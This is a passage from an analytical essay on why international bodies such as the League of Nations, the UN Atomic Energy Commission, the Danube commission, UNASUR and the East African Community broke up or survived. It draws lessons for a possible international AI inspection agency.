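Most organisations survive a member's departure, but few of the cases behind that statistic involve rivals arguing over weapons or territory. Three older bodies are closer precedents for what a serious quarrel between the United States and China could do to an AI agency. The League of Nations was supposed to prevent wars, and the UN Atomic Energy Commission to bring the atomic bomb under international control. The European Commission of the Danube ran the mouth of a river that several powers wanted for themselves. All three ended after great powers had left or been shut out.

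### The League of Nations

The victors of the First World War founded the League of Nations in 1920 to prevent another. Members promised in its founding treaty, the Covenant, to respect each other's territory and to bring disputes to the League or a court before fighting. If a member went to war in breach of these promises, the others were supposed to cut off trade with it. The Covenant also committed members to reduce their armaments.

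The United States never joined the League of Nations, although President Woodrow Wilson had led the effort to create it. In March 1920 the Senate fell seven votes short of the two-thirds needed to approve the peace treaty, which contained the League's Covenant. Any League trade embargo would therefore have to work without the world's largest economy.

The League had a Council, where the great powers had permanent seats, and an Assembly of all members. Most decisions in either body had to be unanimous, so one government could block them, though in some formal disputes the votes of the countries involved did not count. A member could leave on two years' notice if it had met its international obligations, and the Council could expel a member that broke the Covenant.

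In September 1931 Japanese troops began to occupy Manchuria, in north-eastern China. In October the Council voted 13 to 1 to ask Japan to withdraw them by a fixed date, but Japan's lone vote against it defeated the resolution under the unanimity rule. The Council then sent a commission of inquiry under a British politician, Lord Lytton. The commission's report appeared a year after the invasion. By then Japan had set up a puppet state in Manchuria.

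China had meanwhile taken the dispute to the Assembly under the procedure that did not count the parties' votes. In February 1933 the Assembly adopted a report against Japan by 42 votes to 1. The Japanese delegation left the hall, and Japan gave notice of withdrawal a month later. No member imposed sanctions under the Covenant. Britain and France had colonies in Asia to protect and economies in depression, and neither wanted to confront Japan without American help. The unanimity rule had delayed the League, but it does not explain why nobody acted after Japan lost the vote.

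The League of Nations' Disarmament Conference opened in Geneva in February 1932 with about 60 governments, including the United States and the Soviet Union, which were not then League members. The Treaty of Versailles had limited Germany to 100,000 soldiers and banned it from having tanks or military aircraft. Germany wanted the other powers to disarm to its level or let it rearm to theirs. France would not accept either without security guarantees, which Britain and the United States were unwilling to give. A majority vote could not settle the dispute, because a disarmament treaty would have been useless unless the main military powers signed it.

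Germany first left the disarmament talks in the summer of 1932. The other powers brought it back in December by accepting its claim to equal rights in principle. Adolf Hitler took power the next month. In October 1933 Britain presented a plan, with French and American support, under which a system of international supervision would operate for four years before the other powers began to disarm. Germany left the conference the same day and announced that it was leaving the League too. The conference continued into 1934 but never produced a treaty.

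Germany's exit did more direct damage than any other departure from the League, because a European arms agreement made no sense without Germany. But the German army had been secretly testing forbidden weapons in the Soviet Union since the 1920s, and Hitler wanted a much larger army than any likely treaty would have allowed. If Germany had stayed, the talks would probably have lasted longer and given it more time to rearm in secret.

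Italy invaded Abyssinia, now Ethiopia, in October 1935. This time the League acted within weeks. About 50 members agreed that Italy had broken the Covenant, and they banned arms sales and loans to Italy and most imports from it. Each government decided for itself whether to apply these sanctions, so Italy could not block them with its vote.

The sanctions left out oil, which the Italian army needed most. Members doubted that an oil embargo would work while American companies could still sell to Italy, and Britain kept the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships. Dijkstra and Debre note that Britain and France dealt with Italy directly during the crisis because they wanted to stay on good terms with it in case of trouble with Germany. Italy captured the Abyssinian capital in May 1936, and the League lifted the sanctions in July. Italy did not give notice that it was leaving the League until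 December 1937.

| Country | The dispute | The League's response | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Occupied Manchuria from September 1931 | Condemnation in February 1933, without sanctions | Gave notice in March 1933 |
| Germany | Demanded equality in arms | Negotiations | Announced its exit in October 1933 |
| Italy | Invaded Abyssinia in October 1935 | Partial sanctions until July 1936 | Gave notice in December 1937 |
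| Soviet Union | Invaded Finland in November 1939 | Expulsion | Expelled in December 1939 |

The League failed in Manchuria and Abyssinia while the aggressors, Japan and Italy, were still members. Requiring two years' notice before withdrawal made little difference either. A departing member was also supposed to have met its international obligations. Japan plainly had not, but the League did not try to enforce that condition, and Japan even kept the Pacific islands it governed on the League's behalf.

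The Soviet Union joined the League of Nations in 1934, partly out of fear of Germany, and later became the only member the League ever expelled. The League had little influence by the time of the expulsion. Dijkstra and Debre describe its Secretary-General, Joseph Avenol, as following the wishes of the leading members instead of defending the institution. On the day Germany annexed Austria in 1938, he was planting trees on the lawn of the League's headquarters.

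The League's technical work outlived its political role. Japan kept cooperating with some League committees until 1938. During the war, many staff moved from Geneva to places such as London, Princeton and Washington, where they continued to collect economic statistics and monitor the drug trade. Avenol resigned, and his deputy, Sean Lester, stayed in Geneva with a small staff to preserve the organisation for after the war.

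When League of Nations officials arrived at the San Francisco conference that founded the UN in 1945, they had no assigned seats. The League's Assembly met for the last time in April 1946 and voted to dissolve the organization. The UN took over its buildings and archives and hired about 200 of its officials. The League's health work passed to the World Health Organization, its drug control to the UN, and much of its work on education and culture to UNESCO. A 1939 League report also supplied the model for the UN's Economic and Social Council.

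Dijkstra and Debre give two reasons why governments created the UN instead of reforming the League of Nations. Governments wanted the UN to start without the League's reputation for failure, and they needed the two strongest powers to join. The Soviet Union was hostile to the League, which had expelled it, and the US Senate had already rejected membership once. Dijkstra and Debre quote the historian Peter Beck, who called the expulsion "the League's death warrant".

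Japan, Germany and Italy had no say in this decision because they had lost the war. They had helped to discredit the League, but the absence of the United States, which had never joined, and the Soviet Union, which the League had expelled, settled its fate.

### The UN Atomic Energy Commission

The UN General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, set up a commission to propose a system of control that would eliminate atomic weapons and keep nuclear energy peaceful. Only the United States had the bomb at the time. The commission never had its own inspectors.

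The commission's members were the 11 countries on the Security Council, plus Canada when it was not on the council. The commission could adopt a report by majority vote, but the report then had to go to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members could veto it. A majority could therefore recommend a plan that the Soviet Union opposed but could not put it into effect.

A committee led by Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, worked out most of the American plan by March 1946. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of its ideas. The committee did not believe inspection would be enough if countries kept their own enrichment plants and reactors, because inspectors would have to outwit engineers who knew the plants better than they did, and rivals would still suspect each other.

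The committee proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants. Countries could use safer materials for research and power. Any national enrichment plant would be a violation, so inspectors who found one would not need to work out what it was for. This was an early answer to Brundage's "last mile" problem. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries. A government could seize those on its territory, but everyone would know, and it would still need time to make a bomb.

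Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen to represent the United States, presented the plan in June 1946. He added penalties for violations and insisted that no country could use its veto to escape them. Acheson had opposed this because he thought it would make Soviet agreement much less likely and add nothing of practical value. If a great power seized the plants, he reasoned, it would hardly submit to a vote, and the others would still have to decide whether to go to war.

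The order of the steps was just as hard to agree on. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the system of control was working. The Soviet Union would have to let foreigners survey its uranium deposits while the Americans still had their weapons.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Governments would first sign a treaty banning atomic weapons and destroy those they had within three months. They would discuss how to check compliance separately, and the veto would stay. The Americans would have had to give up their bombs with no way of knowing whether anyone else was building them. In July, while the talks continued, the United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.

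On 30 December 1946, ten members of the commission voted for a report based on Baruch's plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Five days earlier, Soviet scientists in Moscow had secretly started their first nuclear reactor.

In June 1947 the Soviet Union proposed periodic international inspections of nuclear plants, which would remain in national hands. The commission's majority thought this far too weak. In outline, the proposal was closer than Baruch's plan to what the IAEA does now, though it left punishment to the Security Council and its veto. The commission reported an impasse in 1948, and the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution approving the majority's plan.

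The UN Atomic Energy Commission suspended its work in July 1949. A month later the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, ending the American monopoly that the Baruch Plan had assumed. The five permanent members of the Security Council and Canada kept meeting in private until January 1950, when the Soviet delegate walked out. He was protesting that the Nationalist government still held China's seat after losing the civil war to the Communists and fleeing to Taiwan. The General Assembly dissolved the commission in January 1952 and gave its task to a new Disarmament Commission, which also dealt with conventional weapons.

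By the time of the walkout, the commission had been deadlocked for more than three years and idle for six months. The immediate dispute was over China's seat, but settling it would not have brought the two sides closer on who should disarm first. The commission left behind a detailed plan but no inspectors or facilities. Five years later, the founders of the IAEA did not revive the idea of international ownership.

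Historians disagree about whether better American terms would have produced an agreement. Barton Bernstein blames both governments. He argues that neither was prepared to take the risks the other demanded, and that American leaders wanted a settlement that would preserve their advantage for as long as possible. On this view, an agreement was already unlikely, and Baruch's penalties and order of steps made it less likely.

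David Holloway, who studied the Soviet bomb programme, doubts that different American behaviour would have changed the result, and concludes that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb in any case. Stalin saw the American bomb as a threat to the balance of power and believed he had to match it. He ordered a crash programme in August 1945, months before the United States had a plan to offer, and Soviet spies had already obtained a detailed description of the American bomb.

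Evidence from the Soviet side makes the full plan look hopeless. Stalin would have had to let an international authority own mines and factories inside one of the world's most secretive countries. A smaller agreement is harder to rule out. Moscow's proposals moved towards inspection in 1947, and in 1948 it offered to begin a ban and a system of control at the same time. These offers may have been propaganda, but the United States did not test them with a modest counter-offer. Historians therefore cannot know how Stalin would have answered one, even though they can find out what he ordered his scientists to do.

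Several of the AI proposals would revive the dispute over sequence. The country with the best systems would want proof that inspections worked before it gave up its lead, and its rivals would see a delay as a way to make that lead permanent.

### The Danube and the Rhine

The treaty that ended the Crimean War in 1856 created the European Commission of the Danube to clear the sandbanks and wrecks that blocked the river's mouths. Its members were Austria, Britain, France, Prussia, Russia, Sardinia and the Ottoman Empire. They expected the work to take two years, but the commission lasted more than eighty.

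The Danube commission gradually acquired powers that few international bodies have ever had. It charged tolls, policed ships, punished captains who broke its rules, ran a hospital and flew its own flag. In 1866, when war had left it close to bankruptcy, it issued bonds at 10% interest, secured by the river tolls. Ardeleanu (2020), in *The European Commission of the Danube, 1856–1948*, writes that by the early twentieth century it had many attributes of an independent state. He quotes the American historian Edward Krehbiel, who in 1918 called it "the most successful experiment in international administration". Shipwrecks on the lower river fell from 111 between 1861 and 1881 to five between 1909 and 1929.

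The commission's decision rule was equally unusual. A majority of the commissioners could change the tolls and navigation rules, and the changes bound every member without further approval. But the commission's mandate was temporary, and governments had to keep renewing it.

Romania resented the commission for two reasons. It had gained control of most of the Danube delta in 1878 and soon wanted its own officials in charge there. In the 1920s it also challenged the commission's authority over a stretch of river between the ports of Galatz and Braila. The governments involved took that dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice (1927), the League-era predecessor of today's world court, which found that the commission had the same powers there as further downstream. The ruling settled the legal question, but Romania still wanted the commission gone.

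The other grievance came from the powers that had lost their seats. After the First World War the victors limited membership to Britain, France, Italy and Romania, which shut out Germany and Russia. A separate International Commission, which did include Germany, ran the river above Braila.

In November 1936 Germany announced that it no longer accepted the peace treaty's rules on its rivers, and it left the commissions for the upper Danube, Rhine, Elbe and Oder. Germany had no seat on the European Commission of the Danube, though Eilstrup-Sangiovanni includes it among the bodies Germany left.

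The response was weak. The US State Department's *Section II.—Navigation*, a commentary on the peace treaty, records that France suggested a joint protest but the governments did not make one. Six of them, including Britain and France, objected separately. Bulgaria, Italy, the Netherlands and Switzerland did not protest. Germany had raised the possibility of separate agreements to protect Dutch and Swiss interests on the Rhine, but these were never made.

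Soon afterwards, the members of the European Commission of the Danube agreed to give up most of its powers. In August 1938, a few weeks before the Munich agreement on Czechoslovakia, Britain and France agreed to transfer those powers to Romania. UK Parliament's *Arrangement and Final Protocol relative to the Exercise of the Powers* (1938) shows that the transfer took effect on 13 May 1939, the day Germany and Italy formally accepted it. Germany, which supposedly destroyed the commission by leaving, had signed an agreement to join it in March 1939, according to BAILII's *Agreement relative to the entry of Germany into the European Commission* (1939), a treaty record in a British legal database.

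In August 1940 Germany declared the commission dissolved. The Soviet Union had just annexed territory on the lower Danube and demanded a say, so Germany revived the commission for a conference that autumn. The talks broke down, reportedly amid a fist fight between the Italian and Soviet delegates.

The wartime Allies met in Belgrade in 1948 to agree on a new system for the Danube. The Soviet Union, which now controlled the votes of nearly all the countries along the river, rejected Western proposals to restore a revised version of the old commission. The majority created a new commission open only to countries on the river. Britain, France and the United States refused to sign, and Eilstrup-Sangiovanni writes that the commitment to free navigation soon withered. The new Danube Commission still exists but lacks its predecessor's independence.

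The Rhine commission, founded in 1815, survived the same German walkout. It too lost Italy, and its work stopped during the war. But the commission says in its own history that German authorities kept helping to revise its police and inspection rules after their government had formally left. Ships going from Switzerland to the Dutch ports still had to pass through Germany, and German shippers needed the rules as much as anyone.

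The United States, Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Switzerland provisionally restarted the commission in 1945, according to *Central Commission for Navigation of the Rhine* (2009). West Germany rejoined in 1950. The commission did not need a new treaty, and CCNR's *Legal basis / Texts* still gives an 1868 convention, since revised, as its legal foundation.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni explains the different outcomes mainly by geography. After the war, Western armies controlled the navigable Rhine and the Soviet Union dominated most of the Danube, and each side kept or replaced the institution on its river to suit its interests. The Danube commission had survived an earlier war and the Great Depression because it was financially independent, but it could not resist once Britain and France gave up its powers and a hostile government controlled the riverbanks.

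The comparison is imperfect because the commissions also differed in design. The Rhine commission left most enforcement to national authorities, so its members had less to resent. Romania had spent decades trying to abolish a commission that exercised police powers on its territory. An AI agency with its own inspectors and the right to shut down data centres could cause similar resentment in the countries that host the largest ones.

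### Did the walkouts cause the collapses?

In these cases it is hard to find an organisation whose work was going reasonably well until a member left, as we would expect if the walkout caused the collapse. Japan had defied the League for 18 months before it gave notice, and Italy left after winning its war. The Atomic Energy Commission had already stopped work. On the Danube, Britain and France gave away the commission's powers themselves. The Disarmament Conference comes closest, since it was still negotiating when Germany left, but it had gone 20 months without resolving the basic dispute between Germany and France.

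Walkouts can still make a bad situation worse. Each departure from the League removed a country that might have joined in sanctions and made it easier for the next one to leave. Germany saw Japan go unpunished for defying the League, and Italy saw both countries leave. The absence of the United States, which never joined, also mattered, because members designing sanctions against Italy had to guess what American oil companies would do. The League might have been bolder with the United States as a member, but an American government that wanted to stay out of foreign wars might have blocked action from within.

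Formal membership is a poor guide to whether a country is cooperating. German officials kept helping with the Rhine rules after Germany left. The Soviet Union was a member of the Atomic Energy Commission while it was secretly building a bomb, and Iran is still in the NPT but has kept inspectors away from its enriched uranium. An AI agency could lose access to American or Chinese data centres years before either government announced it was leaving.

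## What broke up regional and ideologically divided organisations?

An organisation can break up even if no great power leaves. The Union of South American Nations stopped working after its members could not agree on who should run it. The East African Community collapsed after its three members fell out over trade, money and a military coup. Ideology split two older workers' organisations, the First International and the World Federation of Trade Unions.

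### UNASUR: the job nobody could fill

All 12 independent countries of South America signed the treaty creating the Union of South American Nations, or UNASUR, in 2008. It took effect in March 2011 and covered almost every area of policy, from energy and health to defence. Mijares and Nolte (2022), in *UNASUR*, identify Brazil and Venezuela as the main promoters. Brazil wanted a stable region that it could lead and sell to, while President Hugo Chávez of Venezuela wanted a political counterweight to the United States. The region's economies grew by an average of 5.3% a year between 2003 and 2010, helped by high prices for raw materials, so governments had money for both projects.

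The *South American Union of Nations Constitutive Treaty* required general agreement for every UNASUR decision. A meeting could go ahead with three-quarters of the members present, but the absent governments had 30 days to state their position. Any government could exempt itself from a policy it disliked, which made it easier for very different countries to join.

The organisation had only one secretary-general, so no government could opt out of the appointment. The foreign ministers proposed a candidate, whom the presidents appointed for two years at a time. The organisation's presidency passed to a different country each year, so the secretariat in Quito, Ecuador, had to provide most of the continuity.

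Alí Rodríguez, a former Venezuelan foreign minister, was secretary-general from 2012 to 2014. Mijares and Nolte report that he worked from Caracas and never visited the headquarters. His successor, the former Colombian president Ernesto Samper, shielded Venezuela's increasingly authoritarian government from criticism. By the time Samper left in January 2017, more conservative governments had taken power in Argentina, Brazil and Peru.

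Argentina nominated one of its diplomats, José Octavio Bordón, to replace Samper. Seven governments supported him, but Venezuela and Bolivia blocked the appointment. In 2015 Venezuela had voted for Luis Almagro to lead the Organization of American States, which includes the United States, and he had soon become one of the Venezuelan government's harshest critics. According to Mijares and Nolte, Venezuela's government was willing to risk paralysing UNASUR to avoid another leader like Almagro.

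On 20 April 2018 Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Paraguay and Peru stopped taking part in UNASUR. Inter-American Dialogue's *A Requiem for UNASUR* quotes one foreign minister as saying they would stay away until they saw "concrete results". CEPR's *Toward a New UNASUR*, a report by an American think tank that wants to revive the organisation, counts five suspensions, not six. It also notes that the treaty gave members no right to suspend themselves.

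Unasur's treaty let a member leave on six months' notice, and Colombia gave notice in August 2018. Five more countries left in 2019 and Uruguay in 2020. Argentina blamed the vacancy, which had by then lasted more than two years, and an agenda with "high ideological content", according to Diario de Los Andes' *Argentina anuncia su retiro de Unasur debido a crisis en el bloque*. Ecuador also took back the headquarters building, and four years later it had still not decided on a new use for the building, according to Primicias' *Los gobiernos de Brasil y Argentina apuestan por revivir la Unasur* (2023).

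| Countries | What they did | Present status |
|---|---|---|
| Guyana, Suriname, Venezuela | Never moved to leave | Members |
| Bolivia | An interim government announced its exit in 2019, but the lower house of parliament rejected it | Member |
| Peru | Suspended itself in 2018; a bill to leave lapsed in 2021 | Member in law, but suspended |
| Argentina, Brazil, Colombia | Left in 2018–2019 | Rejoined in 2023 |
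| Chile, Ecuador, Paraguay, Uruguay | Left in 2019–2020 | Outside |

UNASUR therefore formally has eight members, but it has had no secretary-general since January 2017 and no president since April 2019. Left-wing presidents brought the three countries back in 2023. Argentina's next president, Javier Milei, soon raised the possibility of leaving again. If UNASUR's last real activity was in 2019, the ten-year rule in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's statistics would not count it as dead until 2029.

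CEPR argues that several exits were legally irregular. Argentina's Congress, for example, did not approve its withdrawal by the majority the constitution requires. Suñe and Long defend the treaty as the only legal framework that covers so many areas of South American cooperation. Long is not a neutral judge, because he was Ecuador's foreign minister under a government that strongly supported UNASUR. Even if he and Suñe are right about the law, a court ruling that a government is still a member would not make it attend meetings.

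### Was the consensus rule to blame?

CEPR says the consensus rule gave every member a veto and played a major part in the paralysis. It recommends letting a majority decide some questions. A majority vote could have given Bordón the job in 2017, since seven of the 12 governments supported him. But Venezuela might then have ignored him or left, and the members would still have disagreed about Venezuela's government.

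Mijares and Nolte think several causes combined to break up UNASUR. Commodity prices fell after 2011, so governments had less to spend on regional projects. The United States began imposing sanctions on Venezuela in December 2014, which pushed the other members to take sides. Brazil, absorbed in its own political crisis, stopped leading. Few South Americans felt a shared identity that might have held the organisation together. For most members, staying came to have drawbacks and no benefits.

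*El regionalismo sudamericano y el giro a la desintegración* puts more weight on how Latin American governments build their institutions. It argues that the political changes of those years gave governments an opportunity to dismantle UNASUR but did not cause the break-up. Events after 2023 partly support this. Three governments returned, but nobody has filled the vacancy. If the swing to the right had been the only problem, the return of Brazil, UNASUR's largest member, should have done more to restart it.

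Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, also blames weak institutions. In March 2026, according to la diaria's *Décima cumbre de la Celac tuvo la presencia de solo tres presidentes*, he said UNASUR and CELAC, a looser forum of 33 Latin American and Caribbean states, had suffered from a lack of solid mechanisms such as a bank. He also said CELAC had practically ceased to exist.

Eight months later, all of CELAC's leaders signed a declaration claiming the post of UN Secretary-General for their region, according to *Consenso latinoamericano sobre Naciones Unidas puede revitalizar a la CELAC, dice experto* (Pintado, 2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Divided governments can still reach consensus when they want the same thing, though agreeing on a candidate is harder than agreeing that the post should go to their region.

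### The East African Community: who gained?

The East African Community had the kind of bank that Lula thinks UNASUR lacked. Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania had inherited a common market and shared railways, harbours, postal services and an airline from British rule. In 1967 they signed a treaty that put all of these under the Community, based in Arusha, Tanzania.

The common market helped Kenya most. Factories had clustered around Nairobi in colonial times, and new investors preferred to build where suppliers, skilled workers and good transport already existed. Kenya sold its neighbours far more manufactured goods than it bought from them. Tanzania and Uganda worried that free trade would keep them buying from Kenyan factories instead of building their own.

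The treaty tried to share the gains more evenly in three ways:

- A country that bought more manufactured goods from a partner than it sold could put a temporary "transfer tax" on some of those imports, to protect its own new factories.
- The three governments paid equal amounts into an East African Development Bank, which was supposed to place 38.75% of its investments in each of Tanzania and Uganda and 22.5% in Kenya.
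- The shared services moved some of their headquarters out of Kenya. The postal service went to Kampala and the harbours to Dar es Salaam, while the railways and airline stayed in Nairobi.

These measures were too small to move much industry, and the three economies were also becoming harder to combine. In February 1967 President Julius Nyerere committed Tanzania to socialism and began nationalising banks and large companies. Kenya kept a market economy and welcomed foreign investors. State companies increasingly decided what Tanzania imported, so a Kenyan manufacturer could face no tariff and still be unable to sell there.

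The three presidents made up the East African Authority, which had the final say, and any one of them could block a decision. In January 1971 Idi Amin, the commander of Uganda's army, overthrew President Milton Obote. Nyerere gave Obote refuge and refused to meet Amin, and the Authority never met again.

Even so, the Community kept going for another six years. Ministers and officials still met, trains still crossed the borders, and the presidents could approve documents without meeting. But nobody could negotiate a new trade agreement or rescue the shared services. By the mid-1970s governments were holding back money that the local branches of these services owed to their headquarters, partly because all three countries were short of foreign currency.

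The final break came between Kenya and Tanzania. Early in 1977 the shared airline stopped flying and Kenya set up its own. Tanzania responded by closing its border with Kenya. The members did not approve a budget for the year beginning on 1 July 1977, and the Community collapsed. Amin's coup had weakened the Community by ending the presidents' meetings, but Kenya and Tanzania would have had serious disputes over trade and money even without him.

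The governments argued about the Community's property until 1984, when a Swiss diplomat, Victor Umbricht, helped them agree on how to divide it. The development bank survived the Community's collapse but had not prevented it. In 1999 the same three countries signed a treaty for a new East African Community, which now has eight members. Its presidents still make decisions by consensus, even though that rule gave each president a veto in the first Community. In the 22 years between the collapse and the new treaty, Tanzania and Uganda fought a war and all three countries changed presidents.

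### What workers' organisations can and cannot show

The members of the First International and the World Federation of Trade Unions were unions, political groups and, in the First International, individual workers, rather than states. No treaty bound these members to stay, and they had no territory from which they could exclude inspectors. They had joined to pursue a common cause, so disagreements about that cause were especially damaging.

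This limits what we can learn about an AI agency from either case. The cases are useful for studying how factions fight over an organisation's rules and offices, because members argued openly about them. They are poor evidence for how governments would behave if they thought their security was at stake, and neither body is the kind of intergovernmental organisation included in the studies of organisational death.

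### The First International: winning the vote and losing the members

British and French trade unionists, together with exiles from other countries, founded the International Workingmen's Association in London in 1864. Historians call it the First International. A congress of delegates set its policy by majority vote and chose a General Council to run it between congresses. Karl Marx soon became the Council's most influential member.

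The Russian anarchist Mikhail Bakunin joined the International in 1868. Marx wanted workers to form political parties and take control of the state, while Bakunin wanted to abolish it and warned that a government ruling in the workers' name would oppress them too. Bakunin's supporters also came to believe that the Council should only pass information between members, while Marx wanted it to direct a common policy. But in 1869, before it was clear who would use the power against whom, Bakunin had supported letting the Council suspend local sections.

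War prevented the 1870 congress. In 1871 the Council instead held a private conference in London, which endorsed workers' parties. Bakunin's allies in the Swiss Jura accused the Council of turning itself into a government and demanded a full congress.

The congress met at The Hague in September 1872. Marx had a majority, partly because Bakunin's Italian supporters boycotted the meeting. The delegates extended the Council's power of suspension to whole national federations. They also expelled Bakunin and his ally James Guillaume over a secret society that Bakunin had organised, and voted narrowly to move the Council to New York. Friedrich Engels, Marx's closest collaborator, proposed the move, probably to keep the Council away from Bakunin's supporters and a group of French revolutionaries in London.

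Marx's side won at the Hague congress but lost most of the organisation. Within days Bakunin's supporters met at Saint-Imier in Switzerland and rejected the congress's decisions. The Spanish, Italian, Belgian and Jura federations sided with them. The New York Council declared that federations which rejected the congress had put themselves outside the International, but this only confirmed their departure. The Council was too far away and too poor to lead those that remained, and a small conference in Philadelphia dissolved it in July 1876. Bakunin's supporters held their last congress the following year.

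### The World Federation of Trade Unions: two bodies instead of one

Unions from both sides of the future Cold War founded the World Federation of Trade Unions in Paris in October 1945. Its largest members included the British Trades Union Congress, the American Congress of Industrial Organizations and the Soviet unions. The American Federation of Labor stayed out because it regarded the Soviet unions as part of the Soviet government.

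The members soon disagreed about the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for rebuilding Europe. Most Western unions supported it, while the Soviet unions and their allies attacked it as a way for the United States to dominate Europe. Another dispute was over the older international bodies for particular trades, such as transport workers. The federation wanted to absorb them as departments, but they refused to give up their independence.

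Western leaders also lost confidence in the federation's staff. The general secretary, Louis Saillant, came from France's largest union confederation, which communists had come to dominate. Western unions accused him of using the federation's publications to support the Soviet side. His freedom was limited, though, because the Soviet unions were by far the largest group and any general secretary would have had to work with them.

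In January 1949 the British, American and Dutch representatives on the federation's executive proposed suspending its work for a year. The others refused, and the three walked out. Most Western unions followed. By December they had founded a rival in London, the International Confederation of Free Trade Unions, and this time the American Federation of Labor joined.

The World Federation of Trade Unions survived its split and still exists today. It kept its members in the Soviet bloc and large communist-led unions in France and Italy, but it could no longer claim to speak for the world's organised workers. An AI agency that split in this way might keep its name, its staff and half its members but be able to inspect only one side's data centres.

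### Five ways to break up

The four histories contain five recurring mechanisms. None of them was at work in every case.

| Mechanism | Where it was present | Where it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Veto over appointments | UNASUR: two governments blocked a candidate whom seven supported | First International: a majority of the congress chose the General Council |
| Disputed distribution of gains | East African Community: Kenya gained most from the common market | UNASUR: it had no common market whose gains members could fight over |
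| Capture of the centre by one faction | World Federation of Trade Unions, according to the Western unions | East African Community: no country controlled the central staff |
| Expulsion | First International: the congress expelled Bakunin and Guillaume | World Federation of Trade Unions: the Western unions chose to leave |
| A rival body to join | World Federation of Trade Unions: the Western unions built a rival within a year | East African Community: its members had no rival East African body to join |

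A veto does the most harm when an organisation needs a new decision to keep operating. If a member blocks a new policy, the old one stays in place, but blocking a secretary-general or a budget may leave the organisation without a leader or money. UNASUR's members could paralyse it in this way by doing nothing. The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues has the same weakness if its consensus rule covers appointments and budgets, because the United States or China could stop inspections without voting against one.

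Members often use a veto because they fear that a rival will capture the organisation. Venezuela blocked Bordón because it had seen what an unfriendly secretary-general could do. Its opponents had a similar fear, having watched a Venezuelan run the organisation from Caracas. The head of an AI agency would matter more than either secretary-general, since that person might decide which laboratory to inspect and what to tell governments about it. The United States and China would both have reason to reject a candidate they suspected of favouring the other.

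A dispute like the East African one over how gains were shared could also arise over AI. Trade made all three countries richer in some respects, but Tanzania and Uganda judged their gains against Kenya's. Countries that accept inspections in return for access to advanced AI may likewise judge theirs against those of the United States and China, where most of the companies are based. A development fund might ease such a dispute, though the East African fund was too small to change where factories were built.

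Expelling a member removes its vote but not its supporters or resources. Marx's expelled opponents took whole federations with them, and the League of Nations lost any remaining influence over the Soviet Union by expelling it. UNASUR needed consensus, so it could not have expelled Venezuela while Bolivia supported it. Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay were able to suspend Venezuela from Mercosur, a smaller trade bloc, in 2017 because it had no ally there to object. For an inspection agency, expelling a state would be close to self-defeating, since inspectors would lose their right to visit the country that worried other members most.

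Rival bodies came too late to have caused these splits. The Western unions founded theirs after walking out, and South America's conservative governments launched PROSUR, an alternative to UNASUR, in March 2019, almost a year after six members had suspended their participation in UNASUR. A rival has more effect on whether members return. The Western unions built a strong new organisation, and most never returned to the old one. PROSUR achieved little, and three of the countries that had left UNASUR later rejoined, although elections at home were the immediate reason. The United States and China could each attract enough allies and money to sustain an AI agency of their own, so a split between them would probably resemble the unions' lasting split more than UNASUR's.

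## What has kept divided organisations working?

The United States and the Soviet Union belonged to the UN, the IAEA and many smaller bodies throughout the Cold War, and most of these organisations still exist. Their members disagreed at least as much as UNASUR's did. Some of these bodies gave the strongest countries guaranteed seats. Others kept to a technical task, made it easy for members to return after walking out, or left the worst dispute out of the agreement.

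### Guaranteed seats and vetoes

The five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto sanctions against themselves. The League of Nations gave its great powers less protection, since Japan could not block the Assembly's report against it.

The veto also gives these countries a reason to attend. In January 1950 the Soviet delegate began boycotting the Council in a dispute over China's seat. North Korea invaded South Korea that June, and the Council recommended that UN members help the South. The Soviet Union could have vetoed this if its delegate had been present. He returned on 1 August. No permanent member has tried a long boycott since, and none has ever left the UN.

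The veto, however, prevents the Security Council from acting against the five countries most able to start a large war. On 25 February 2022, a day after invading Ukraine, Russia vetoed a resolution deploring the invasion. The General Assembly condemned the invasion the following week by 141 votes to 5, but it cannot order sanctions.

The IAEA's Board protects powerful members less, because a majority can outvote them. In March 2022 the Board voted 26 to 2 to deplore Russia's actions at Ukrainian nuclear sites, but Russia stayed in the agency and on the Board.

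That does not prove the seat kept Russia in. Members of ICAO, the civil aviation agency, voted Russia off its governing council in October 2022, and OPCW members did the same a year later, but Russia remained a member of both. It probably had other reasons to stay, such as wanting its airliners to keep flying abroad.

### A narrow technical task

In the early years of the telegraph, a clerk at the border often had to write out a telegram going abroad and hand it to a clerk on the other side to send on. Twenty European governments met in Paris in 1865 to agree on common rules. The organisation they founded is now the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which sets technical standards and coordinates the use of radio frequencies and satellite orbits. A country that left would still have to follow most of the ITU's rules to connect its calls and avoid radio interference, but it would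 no longer have a vote on them.

Technical cooperation has survived even world wars. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that 16% of technical organisations ended between 1939 and 1949, compared with 38% of other organisations. Fourteen organisations founded before 1914 survived both wars and still exist, and most of them deal with matters such as measurement, science or the post. A body that ran a lighthouse near Tangier also survived both wars, although its members fought on opposite sides. It closed in 1958, after Morocco became independent.

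Being first helped the ITU too. Governments set up several other telecommunications bodies between 1906 and 1937, but by then countries had built their systems around the ITU's rules. The newer bodies eventually closed and the ITU took over their work.

Doing technical work won't keep an organisation together if its members refuse to cooperate. Controlling locusts was uncontroversial, but newly independent African countries would not share the International Red Locust Control Service with South Africa and Portugal, which still had African colonies. The newly independent countries left to form their own organisation, and the old one dissolved in 1970.

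The ITU came close to a political split in Dubai in December 2012, when governments met to update its 1988 regulations on international telecommunications. Russia, China and many developing countries wanted the ITU to have a larger role in internet matters. The United States and its allies feared that new articles on spam and network security would help governments justify censorship. The chairman had promised to work by consensus, but on the last evening Iran called for a vote on a disputed passage and won 77 to 33.

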